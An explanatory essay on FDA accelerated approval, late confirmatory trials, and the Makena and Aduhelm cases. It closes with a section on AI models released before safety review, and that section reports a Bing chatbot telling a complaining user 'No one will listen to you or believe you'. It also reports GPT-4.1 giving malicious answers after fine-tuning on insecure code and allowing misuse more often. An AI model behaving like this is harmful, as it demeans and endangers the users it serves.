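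The FDA approved Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in February 2021. In the confirmatory trial, patients who took Pepaxto had a higher risk of death than those who took the comparison drug. The FDA made its final decision to withdraw the approval three years after granting it.

### How often the trials are late

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) lists every confirmatory trial the FDA required for drugs given accelerated approval between January 2012 and July 2021. There were 177 trials for 140 approved uses (one drug can have several). The FDA had allowed a median of 3.5 years to finish. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had been completed or had reached their deadline, and 54 of those were late. Companies had completed 27 of the late trials, typically about a year after the deadline, and had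 withdrawn the drug's use in 3 cases. The other 24 were still unfinished, at a median of 1.8 years overdue.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), seems to give a milder picture. Of 278 applications approved since 1992, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those (34%) had missed an original completion date. Four were between 5 and nearly 12 years late. Beakes-Read and colleagues, who all worked for the drug company Amgen, considered only 8 of the same 278 approvals to be in trouble.

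These figures differ mostly because they count different things. Suppose a trial was due in 2018 and reported good results in 2020. Deshmukh and colleagues would count it as late. The inspector general would leave it out, because it had finished by 2022, and the Amgen analysis would list the drug as a success. Of the 101 unfinished trials in Deshmukh's data, 24 were overdue, which is much closer to the inspector general's figure.

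The Amgen analysis also excluded 77 drugs that had been on sale for less than 3.2 years, and it counted a trial as on time if it was meeting a revised deadline. Of the 22 older approvals it counted as on time, 12 had revised deadlines. Some extensions are reasonable, but patients wait just as long for the evidence either way, so the original deadline is the better measure.

The latest count is smaller. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, found 24 required trials past their original due date in January 2026, by a median of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late. The paper also estimated how many Americans were eligible for each drug, from about 334 people with a rare soft-tissue cancer to around 35,000 with one genetic type of lung cancer. The number who took each drug is probably lower.

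### What happens to the drugs

Late confirmatory trials matter less if nearly all the drugs turn out to work. Two other groups have counted outcomes across the whole programme: the non-profit Friends of Cancer Research, in *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, and the consultancy Precision AQ, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*.

| Analysis | Approvals counted | Confirmed | Pending | Withdrawn |
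|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278, all diseases, to December 2021 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344, all diseases, to December 2024 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Precision AQ | 291, all diseases, to December 2025 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer only, approved to 2022 and followed to August 2024 | 61% | 20% | 18% |

The count to 2025 is smaller than the count to 2024, but the two cover different products. Precision AQ left out vaccines, blood products, gene and cell therapies, and new formulations of the same drug, while Friends of Cancer Research included vaccines. The FDA's list, *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025), had reached 333 by June 2025.

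The confirmed share depends heavily on how many recent approvals a study includes, because their trials have had little time to finish. Of the 110 pending approvals in the Friends of Cancer Research data, 87 were less than five years old. The studies agree closely on settled approvals. The FDA confirmed 81% of them in each of the first three studies and 77% in the cancer study. The drugs still pending may do somewhat worse, since weak drugs tend to stay pending longer.

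### Why the trials run late

Critics of the programme mostly blame incentives. Once a drug is on sale, its trial can struggle to recruit because patients can get the drug without risking a placebo, as under expanded access. The company also has little reason to hurry, because it is already selling the drug and, while a good result would protect those sales, a bad one could end them.

The inspector general found that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials, or about $250 million per drug per year. If a trial has a one in five chance of failing, delaying the result by a year preserves an expected sum of roughly $50 million in sales to these two programmes alone. This incentive doesn't prove that any company stalled on purpose, but it could delay a trial by leading a company to give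 it less money and attention than a new product.

Companies also have reasons to finish. Insurers sometimes restrict coverage of unconfirmed drugs, and USC Schaeffer Center (2025) notes that Medicare's administrators have done so. The reasons for the 12 revised deadlines in the Amgen analysis were mostly ordinary, too:

- Four cancer trials needed more time because patients' disease was progressing more slowly than expected.
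- Three ran into problems caused by the Covid-19 pandemic.
- Two had to wait for results from another delayed study.
- Two involved changes to the trial plan after comments or a request from the FDA.
- One had no published explanation.

Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* adds two causes of delay that the inspector general named: changes in standard treatment, which can make a planned comparison out of date, and sales of a drug to another company.

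Confirmatory trials are harder to complete for rare diseases. Friends of Cancer Research notes that recruitment is a particular problem for rare diseases other than cancer. In Deshmukh's data, 15 of the 16 non-cancer trials that had come due were late, compared with 39 of 84 cancer trials. But 14 of those 16 were for blood disorders, so the comparison is weak evidence about genetic or neurological diseases. Within cancer, Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with orphan status, which the US gives to treatments for rare diseases, took a median of 3.4 years to confirm, compared with 2.6 years for others, though that difference could be due to chance.

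Slow outcomes are a weaker explanation for missed deadlines because the FDA already allows for them, giving companies a median of 8.7 years for genetic diseases and 3.5 years for cancer. A slow disease explains why patients wait a long time for an answer, but it should make a trial miss its deadline only if it progresses more slowly than expected.

Delay is much more strongly linked to when the confirmatory trial starts. In Tibau's study, the FDA confirmed drugs after a median of 2.8 years if the trial had begun before approval, and 5.6 years if it had not. The same pattern holds for cancer drugs that fail. According to FDA data reported by The Cancer Letter, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years when the trial was already running and 7.3 years when it was not.

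Part of the gap in Tibau's data exists because a trial that starts earlier will usually finish earlier. IntuitionLabs cites a study of non-cancer drugs in which trials that began after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start. If cancer drugs are similar, that delay would account for about half of the gap. Slower recruitment could explain the rest, or companies that start early may have more money and easier diseases to study.

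Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that showed less benefit in their early trials took longer to confirm. They scored each drug's early trial on a European scale that weighs survival, side effects and quality of life. Low-scoring drugs took a median of 3.8 years to confirm, compared with 2.4 years for the others. Drugs with a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning, took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 years for those without one.

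We would expect weaker drugs to take longer to confirm if companies delay trials when they fear the result, but also if every company worked as fast as it could, because a small benefit takes more patients and more time to detect. The study can't separate the two explanations. Its main analysis also covered only drugs that the FDA eventually confirmed, so it missed the ones still waiting. The cause hardly matters to a patient or doctor, because either way a drug that has gone unconfirmed for years is more likely to be weak.

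Withdrawn drugs provide the best evidence that slow research is not the only reason confirmatory trials are late. Precision AQ found published reasons for 37 withdrawals, and in about 10 of them the company had never run the required trial.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Before 2022, the FDA had little power to act when confirmatory trials ran late. AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* describes the formal withdrawal process as long and onerous, so officials usually tried to persuade companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily. In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which changed the rules in three ways.

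First, the FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. It must also set the trial's conditions, which can include the number of patients to enrol by a given date, the study plan and the completion date (FDA Law Blog, *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough*, 2025).

While the trial runs, the company must report its progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If the company does not meet the conditions because it was not diligent, or if the trial fails, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

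The law did not define "under way", so a company could register a trial and then do very little. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, reported that the FDA proposed three requirements in draft guidance from January 2025: the trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must give good reason to expect it to finish on time, and it must have started enrolling patients. The FDA may sometimes want enrolment to be complete before approval (Clinical Leader, 2026). This would largely solve the recruitment problem, since every patient would have joined before the drug went on sale.

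According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the agency also said that labels must describe the uncertainty about a drug's benefit. Such a label helps doctors who read it, but it is much weaker than the consent form a patient signs under expanded access.

Many of the new powers are "discretionary rather than mandatory", according to a researcher quoted in an NPR report carried by BTPM (2023). Some flexibility is sensible. Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn't Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports that patient groups and companies argued a blanket rule would hurt rare-disease research, because a company might have to pay for a large trial before knowing whether the FDA would accept its surrogate endpoint.

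But discretion only helps if the FDA uses it well. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 approvals and identified concerns with three, all of which the FDA had granted despite doubts from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is running late.

### Whether the reform has worked

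Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials earlier. Ten of the 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The FDA had also begun turning down drugs whose confirmatory trials were not far enough along.

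It is harder to say how much of this is due to FDORA. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer drugs from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to confirmation fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Most of the second period came before FDORA, as did a wave of withdrawals. Pink Sheet's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counted 20 since December 2020, mostly after pressure from the FDA's cancer office.

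These medians also probably overstate the improvement. A drug approved in 2021 can only appear in the figures for 2024 if its case was settled within three years, so the recent group excludes the slowest drugs. Precision AQ's data support this. Drugs confirmed between 2015 and 2025 took a median of under three years, but companies expect to need about four years for approvals from 2021 to 2025 that are still pending. The four-year figure excludes the fastest recent drugs, so the true average is probably between the two.

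The FDA can now withdraw an approval quickly once it has the evidence. It withdrew Zepzelca's approval less than four months after the company announced the failed trial, but patients had already been using the drug for six years. Withdrawal can still be slow when a company resists. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's cancer chief at the time, called the Pepaxto case "arduous".

A failed trial also doesn't always lead to withdrawal. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that a confirmatory trial of two of its drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, had missed its main goal, but said it would still ask the FDA about full approval. A related Sarepta drug, Exondys 51, was still unconfirmed in August 2026, almost ten years after its accelerated approval.

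Companies may be doing better than in 2022, when the inspector general found 35 applications with overdue trials, since only 24 trials were overdue in January 2026. But the two studies counted different things, and many drugs approved since FDORA have not yet reached their deadlines, so a fair test of the reform will need several more years. More broadly, Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many studies the FDA had ordered after approval, including studies of medical devices, were behind schedule or overdue.

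### Do patients come out ahead?

Defenders of accelerated approval argue that critics focus on a few bad cases, such as Makena and Aduhelm. Most drugs pass their confirmatory trials, and Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* reported that only 6% of products approved at least ten years earlier were still on sale without the promised evidence. Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which researchers can't test without an outbreak.

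Accelerated approval also gets good drugs to patients years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 US patients by 2022. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated 76,164 years among 178,708 Medicare patients. The second total is much smaller, but it covers only one insurance programme. The average gains per patient are about three and a half months and five months, respectively. These are real gains for people with advanced cancer, and making every drug wait for its final trial would have sacrificed many of these gains.

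The gains were unevenly spread. In the study by Naci and colleagues, three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer produced 68% of the years of life gained. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug shown to lengthen life for their type of cancer. About 30,000 patients, or 17%, took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. The estimated cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

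Drugs can also be confirmed without direct evidence that they help patients, because the FDA sometimes accepts another surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial. For 23 of the 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, every confirmatory trial used only surrogate endpoints. Of the 102 confirmed cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, 34 had evidence of longer survival. Another study, described in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), followed 46 cancer approvals granted in 2013–2017 for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, but only 43% had evidence of a clinical benefit.

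Survival is a demanding test, and some of these drugs may help in other ways. In Tibau's study, 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life found an improvement. Trials can also miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better outcomes in ordinary practice for most of the drugs it studied. Three of the four authors work for Genentech, a drug company, and patients who receive a new drug may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

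Still, the FDA has much less power to demand better evidence once it grants regular approval. Further trials become harder to enforce and the drug becomes harder to withdraw, according to a researcher on the 46-approval study in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. Many companies now avoid accelerated approval altogether. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most recent cancer approvals based on surrogate endpoints came through the regular route, where FDORA's rules on confirmatory trials do not apply.

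## Makena and Aduhelm: who carried the cost of missing proof

Two of the three approvals that worried the inspector general were for Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, and Aduhelm, an infusion for Alzheimer's disease. No trial ever confirmed that either drug helped patients. Makena cost the public far more, largely because public insurance had to pay for it but could mostly refuse to pay for Aduhelm.

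### How Makena reached the market

Makena contains a synthetic version of progesterone, a hormone that helps the womb sustain a pregnancy. In a trial published in 2003, 463 women who had previously had a premature baby received weekly injections of the hormone or a placebo. In the hormone group, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% in the placebo group.

FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) shows that the 55% rate of early birth among untreated women was well above the rate of about 37% that the researchers had expected. Women who took the drug gave birth early about as often as the researchers had expected untreated women to. The trial also drew more than a quarter of its participants from a single university.

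The researchers had not designed the trial to show whether the babies were healthier. Babies born later usually are, but FDA reviewers pointed out that early labour may be a reaction to something harmful in the womb, in which case delaying birth could make things worse. In 2006 the agency's advisers voted 16–5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring babies' health. The FDA declined to approve the drug in its first two reviews. After new research showed that babies born at 34 to 36 weeks do worse than full-term babies, it approved Makena in February 2011 on condition that the company finish a larger trial.

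That trial, PROLONG, started in 2009, so it was already under way at approval, as the FDA may now require. The early start did not help much. The trial still took until 2018 because many places were unfilled when Makena went on sale, and few American women enrolled after that. The company had to recruit mostly abroad. Of the 1,708 women who took part, 621 were in Russia, 420 in Ukraine and 391 in the United States, and most of the Americans had joined before approval.

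The company announced the results in March 2019. In the Makena group, 11.0% of women gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group. Death or serious complications affected 5.4% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group. Makena also showed no benefit on the original measure, birth before 37 weeks, which occurred in 23% of the Makena group and 22% of the placebo group.

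### Four years from failure to withdrawal

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results to the FDA's proposal to withdraw | March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 months |
| Proposal to the FDA's agreement to hold a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 months |
| Agreement to the hearing itself | August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 months |
| Hearing to final decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | Just under 6 months |

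Makena's owner, AMAG, asked for a hearing nine days after the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug, and Covis Pharma continued to oppose withdrawal after taking the drug over. But their resistance explains only part of the delay. The FDA took 19 months to propose withdrawal and ten more to decide whether to grant a hearing. Much of the following year went to choosing advisers, drafting questions and settling disputes over documents, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). The faster procedure that Congress created in December 2022 did not apply to cases already in progress.

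At the hearing, 14 of 15 advisers voted to take Makena off the market. In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw it but, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*, asked for a 21-week "wind-down" so that women could finish treatment and the company could use up its stock. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, and its chief scientist refused, and on 6 April they withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions with immediate effect. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had forced a drug approved on early data off the market; in every earlier case, the company had yielded.

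Makena had been on sale for twelve years and two months, including just over four years after the company announced that the trial had failed.

### Who paid for Makena

Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, covered 42% of US births in 2019. It must cover almost any approved drug whose maker has agreed to pay it rebates, so it could not drop Makena when the trial failed. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) estimated that Medicaid spent $354.8 million on Makena between 2019 and 2021, after rebates. At that rate, the four years between the failed trial and withdrawal would have cost Medicaid about $480 million. Use was falling, so the total may be nearer $400 million.

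These are rough numbers. The centre's upper estimate for the three years, including generics, was $820 million. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the inspector general put Medicaid's spending on Makena at nearly $700 million, but that figure covered 2018 to 2021, and the inspector general may have handled rebates differently.

Between 2019 and 2021, almost all of Medicaid's spending on the hormone went to the brand-name version, Makena. Generic versions made up 56% of claims but only 2% of spending. Makena's list price was $803 a week, or about $16,000 for a full course of 20 injections.

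Private insurers had more freedom to refuse coverage but didn't use it. Citeline's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure* describes Tufts Medical Center research that found private plans kept covering the drug without restrictions. The researchers suggested that the FDA may have encouraged this by leaving Makena on the market. Insurers seem to have treated continued approval as a reason to keep paying, even though the trial results were public.

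Patients also risked blood clots, depression and allergic reactions from Makena, and a woman could need up to 20 injections during a pregnancy. The Center for Evidence-based Policy counted 66,260 Medicaid members who received the hormone, branded or generic, in those three years, and thought the total over twelve years could be 200,000 or more.

The children were also exposed and could not consent, which makes them a clear medical example of third parties. A 2022 study reported more cancer among people whose mothers had taken the same hormone during pregnancy. The study had limitations, and the FDA treated cancer as a possible risk, not an established one. Mothers could accept a risk on their children's behalf in the hope of a healthier birth, but PROLONG found no sign of that benefit.

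### The case for keeping Makena

KFF Health News' *Call For FDA To Withdraw Preterm Birth Drug Divides Doctors and Insurers* reported that doctors were divided because the two trials had produced different results. Covis argued that PROLONG had enrolled women at lower risk and that Makena might still help those at high risk. The women in PROLONG were at lower risk, since 22% of its placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% in the first trial.

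But PROLONG also included some high-risk women, whom the drug should have helped if Covis was right. FDA statisticians looked separately at Black women, American women and women with more than one earlier premature birth, and found no benefit in any group. At the hearing, Covis relied on a group of 87 women, about 5% of the participants. In an earlier filing, it had defined its high-risk group partly by the rate of early births among placebo patients at each trial site. That method can make an ineffective drug look effective, because it selects sites where the placebo group happened to do badly.

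Covis had a stronger case when it said that PROLONG had not proved Makena useless. The results are consistent with anything from about four fewer births before 35 weeks per 100 women to about three more. For this reason, one adviser abstained from the vote on whether Makena was effective. Another, Dr Ellenberg, thought the drug's effect was as uncertain as it had been before anyone studied it, but voted against Makena because a drug needs evidence that it works.

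Supporters also argued that women had no other approved treatment, and that withdrawal would hurt Black women most because they have more premature births. Ellenberg answered, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." This is persuasive because an unmet need doesn't justify side effects without evidence of a benefit.

Covis also proposed running another trial while Makena stayed on sale. The FDA expected the trial to take about ten more years, and PROLONG had already shown how hard it would be to recruit American women. The panel's patient representative said that if the drug were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial.

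The company's warning about pharmacies was more serious. Some pharmacies had mixed the hormone to order before 2011, and Covis expected women to go back to them, so withdrawing the drug would not necessarily end its use. These pharmacies do not have to meet the same manufacturing standards. BioPharma Dive reported that Califf left this problem to the FDA's drug centre.

### How Aduhelm won approval

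Aduhelm is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two large trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then analysed the full data and found that patients on the high dose seemed to decline more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

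*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, reports that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year, and together wrote the briefing document for the agency's advisers. In November 2020, none of those advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval. The FDA continued to consider it until April 2021, when an internal council of experts reacted unfavourably. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. It approved Aduhelm on 7 June, reasoning that a drug that reduced amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that three advisers resigned.

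Janet Woodcock, then acting head of the FDA, called the evidence "very, very solid" and pointed out that the advisers had not voted on accelerated approval, according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*. They had not voted on it only because the FDA changed the basis for approval after they met and did not ask them to vote again. The HHS inspector general later recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its new accelerated approval council. The FDA disagreed and had not acted on the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

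Aduhelm's original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in the early stages. Biogen staff worried that nobody knew how safe the drug was for patients at later stages, but the company accepted the broad label and asked for a narrower one only after public criticism.

Aduhelm raised safety concerns early. According to its label, brain scans showed swelling, bleeding or both in 41% of trial patients on the full dose, compared with 10% on placebo. Swelling appeared in 35% and 3%, respectively. About a quarter of the full-dose patients with swelling or bleeding had symptoms, such as headache or confusion, and a few cases were serious.

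In its approval letter, the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial, so Biogen could have sold Aduhelm for eight years before anyone knew whether it worked.

### Medicare's decision to pay only inside studies

Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. It expected Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over, to cover more than 85% of its target patients, and calculated that the drug could cost the programme $12 billion in one year. Medicare raised its standard monthly premium by $21.60 for 2022 and attributed about half of the increase to a reserve for Aduhelm. Millions of older people therefore paid towards a drug that very few of them took, although Medicare lowered the premium the following year, partly because it had not needed the reserve.

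In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only when patients received them in a randomised trial approved by the FDA or supported by the National Institutes of Health. If a drug later won ordinary approval, Medicare would accept a less demanding study that followed patients in normal practice. Officials call this coverage with evidence development.

The rule addressed the recruitment problem that had slowed PROLONG. Most patients could not get Aduhelm at public expense outside a trial, so joining one did not mean giving up a drug they could otherwise have had. Researchers also checked participants' brain scans and recorded any harms, and participants signed a consent form explaining that the drug was unproven.

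Patient groups objected that Medicare was withholding a drug the FDA had approved. A trial is also of little use to people who live far from a site or are too ill to qualify, and those who join may get a placebo. Wealthy patients could still buy the drug themselves. These objections are serious, but they would be stronger if Aduhelm had been shown to work.

The rule also could not make Biogen finish its trial. In January 2024 the company said it would stop selling Aduhelm, after what MedPath calls a disappointing launch, and put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments. The confirmatory trial, ENVISION, had enrolled about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites, according to Pink Sheet, and Biogen planned to end it that May. Those patients had accepted the risk of brain swelling partly to help answer a question that Biogen then left unanswered. Such a rule would work better if the company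 also had to pay to finish the trial after dropping the drug.

Aduhelm's defenders argued that no available treatment slowed the disease and that patients could not recover what they lost while waiting. Later evidence partly supports them. In a 2022 trial of Leqembi, another antibody that removes amyloid, patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale over 18 months. Removing amyloid can therefore help a little, at least with one drug, but this doesn't show that Aduhelm worked. The effect was also small enough that patients probably lost little by waiting for better evidence.

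### Who was responsible, and what injured patients could claim

| | Makena | Aduhelm |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on its use | The FDA, then each woman and her doctor | The FDA, then patients and doctors, with Medicare deciding whether to pay |
| Information for doctors and patients | A label stating that no controlled trial had shown healthier babies | A label stating that approval was based on amyloid, with a warning about swelling and bleeding |
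| Who watched for harm | The company, which had to report side effects to the FDA; doctors, who could choose to; PROLONG's researchers | The company and doctors in the same way, plus brain scans during treatment; ENVISION's researchers |
| Who paid | Medicaid and private insurers | Medicare inside approved trials; otherwise mostly patients or other insurers |
| What ended access | An FDA order after a hearing | Biogen's decision to stop |

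Neither drug's maker had the legal immunity that companies have under Right to Try. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval does not generally prevent a patient from suing the maker of a brand-name drug for failing to warn of a danger. But both drugs' labels warned of their main known risks, which makes such a claim difficult.

Patients who took generic versions of Makena were in a weaker position to sue. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court blocked most failure-to-warn claims against generic manufacturers because they must copy the brand's label and cannot strengthen it. Two women could therefore take the same hormone and suffer the same blood clot, but only the one whose pharmacy supplied the brand could sue the manufacturer over its warning.

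Patients whose only complaint is that the drug did not work have even less legal recourse. A woman who took Makena and still gave birth early would have to prove that the drug caused the early birth, but PROLONG suggests that it made no difference. She might try to recover the price under consumer protection law, but an insurer had usually paid it.

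## AI models released before their safety tests or reports were finished

Biogen and the owners of Makena needed the FDA's permission to sell a drug on incomplete evidence. Between 2022 and 2025, AI companies mostly decided for themselves whether to release models before safety tests or reports were finished. Microsoft tested a model on the public before a safety board had approved it. Google and xAI published safety reports for models weeks after releasing them, and OpenAI decided that one of its models did not need a report.

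### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft put the unreleased GPT-4 into a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, says OpenAI had advised against the test and users did not know about it.

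On 23 November 2022, a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a researcher who found the post and said the Microsoft representative handling it had no idea what was going on. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the exchange was genuine. Microsoft had been testing older models in India since late 2020, so Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4.

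Eleven weeks after the complaint, Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users, and some of them received similar replies. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but Gupta had apparently already encountered them outside the lab and reported them to Microsoft. The company told Semafor that lessons from India had helped to shape the new Bing. If so, either this complaint did not reach the people preparing the launch or they did not consider it a reason to wait. According to Business Standard, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about launching so early.

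Microsoft took more than a year to confirm what it had tested. In February 2023, it said the chat feature it began testing in India was based on "earlier models". When OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March, Microsoft acknowledged that the new Bing had used an early version of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported. Until then, even people who had knowingly joined the Bing preview did not know for certain which model they were using. In October, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the joint safety board's review process had covered GPT-4.

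The lack of approval in India became a public issue in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time, but then reversed its position. Madhyamam dates the reversal to 2026, but Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, had already described it in an August 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

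OpenAI said much less in public. Its spokeswoman answered the whistleblowers by defending the company's safety record in general terms. Most of what is known about its leaders' role comes from insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test in India. He also told them that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

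In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She seems to have been describing a separate attempt to avoid a safety review.

In India, the customer, Microsoft, rather than the developer, OpenAI, insisted on early access. Microsoft, the deployer, was also OpenAI's largest investor, so OpenAI was poorly placed to enforce their agreement. The safety board Microsoft bypassed existed only because the two companies had agreed to have one, whereas a doctor who gives a patient an unapproved drug under expanded access without involving an ethics board breaks federal rules. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

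### Three models released without a report in 2025

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Model card in mid-April | About 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Not applicable | It was not a "frontier" model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | 42 days | No public explanation at launch |

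Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that the company used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, get feedback and improve it. She said Google had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and would publish a model card when it became generally available. This is a reasonable argument for a small trial, because the model may change before a detailed report is of much use. But within a week, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone with a free account. The GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026 was much more limited, because the US government approved access customer by customer, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026).

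In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies at the summit had agreed to report publicly on their models' risks and to explain outsiders' role in testing them. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The two sides partly disagreed about when a release begins. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Google how long outside evaluators had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment. The longest access was more than three weeks and no more than five. But the institute lists the tested version as "Preview 05-06", which Google released on 6 May, six weeks after the public first got the model. Testing that version could count as "pre-deployment" only if deployment meant general availability, which came in June. These tests came too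 late for a business that had connected Gemini to its product in March.

OpenAI said it did not write a system card for GPT-4.1 because other models were more capable, so this one was unlikely to create new dangers. That reasoning makes sense for the most extreme risks, such as help with making weapons. It is less convincing for ordinary business risks, because a model can be less capable than the best one available and still behave worse than the one it replaces.

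Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, two outside groups found that it behaved worse in some tests than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Researchers led by Owain Evans trained both models further on insecure computer code, and GPT-4.1 then gave malicious answers more often. SplxAI, a start-up, ran about 1,000 simulated cases, in which GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often. SplxAI attributed this to the way GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions, which resembles the trait that later caused Parloa trouble with GPT-5.1. OpenAI first sold GPT-4.1 only to developers building their own products, and these developers, who most needed the comparison with GPT-4o, had to wait for outsiders to make it. OpenAI published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 a month after the launch, when it added the model to ChatGPT.

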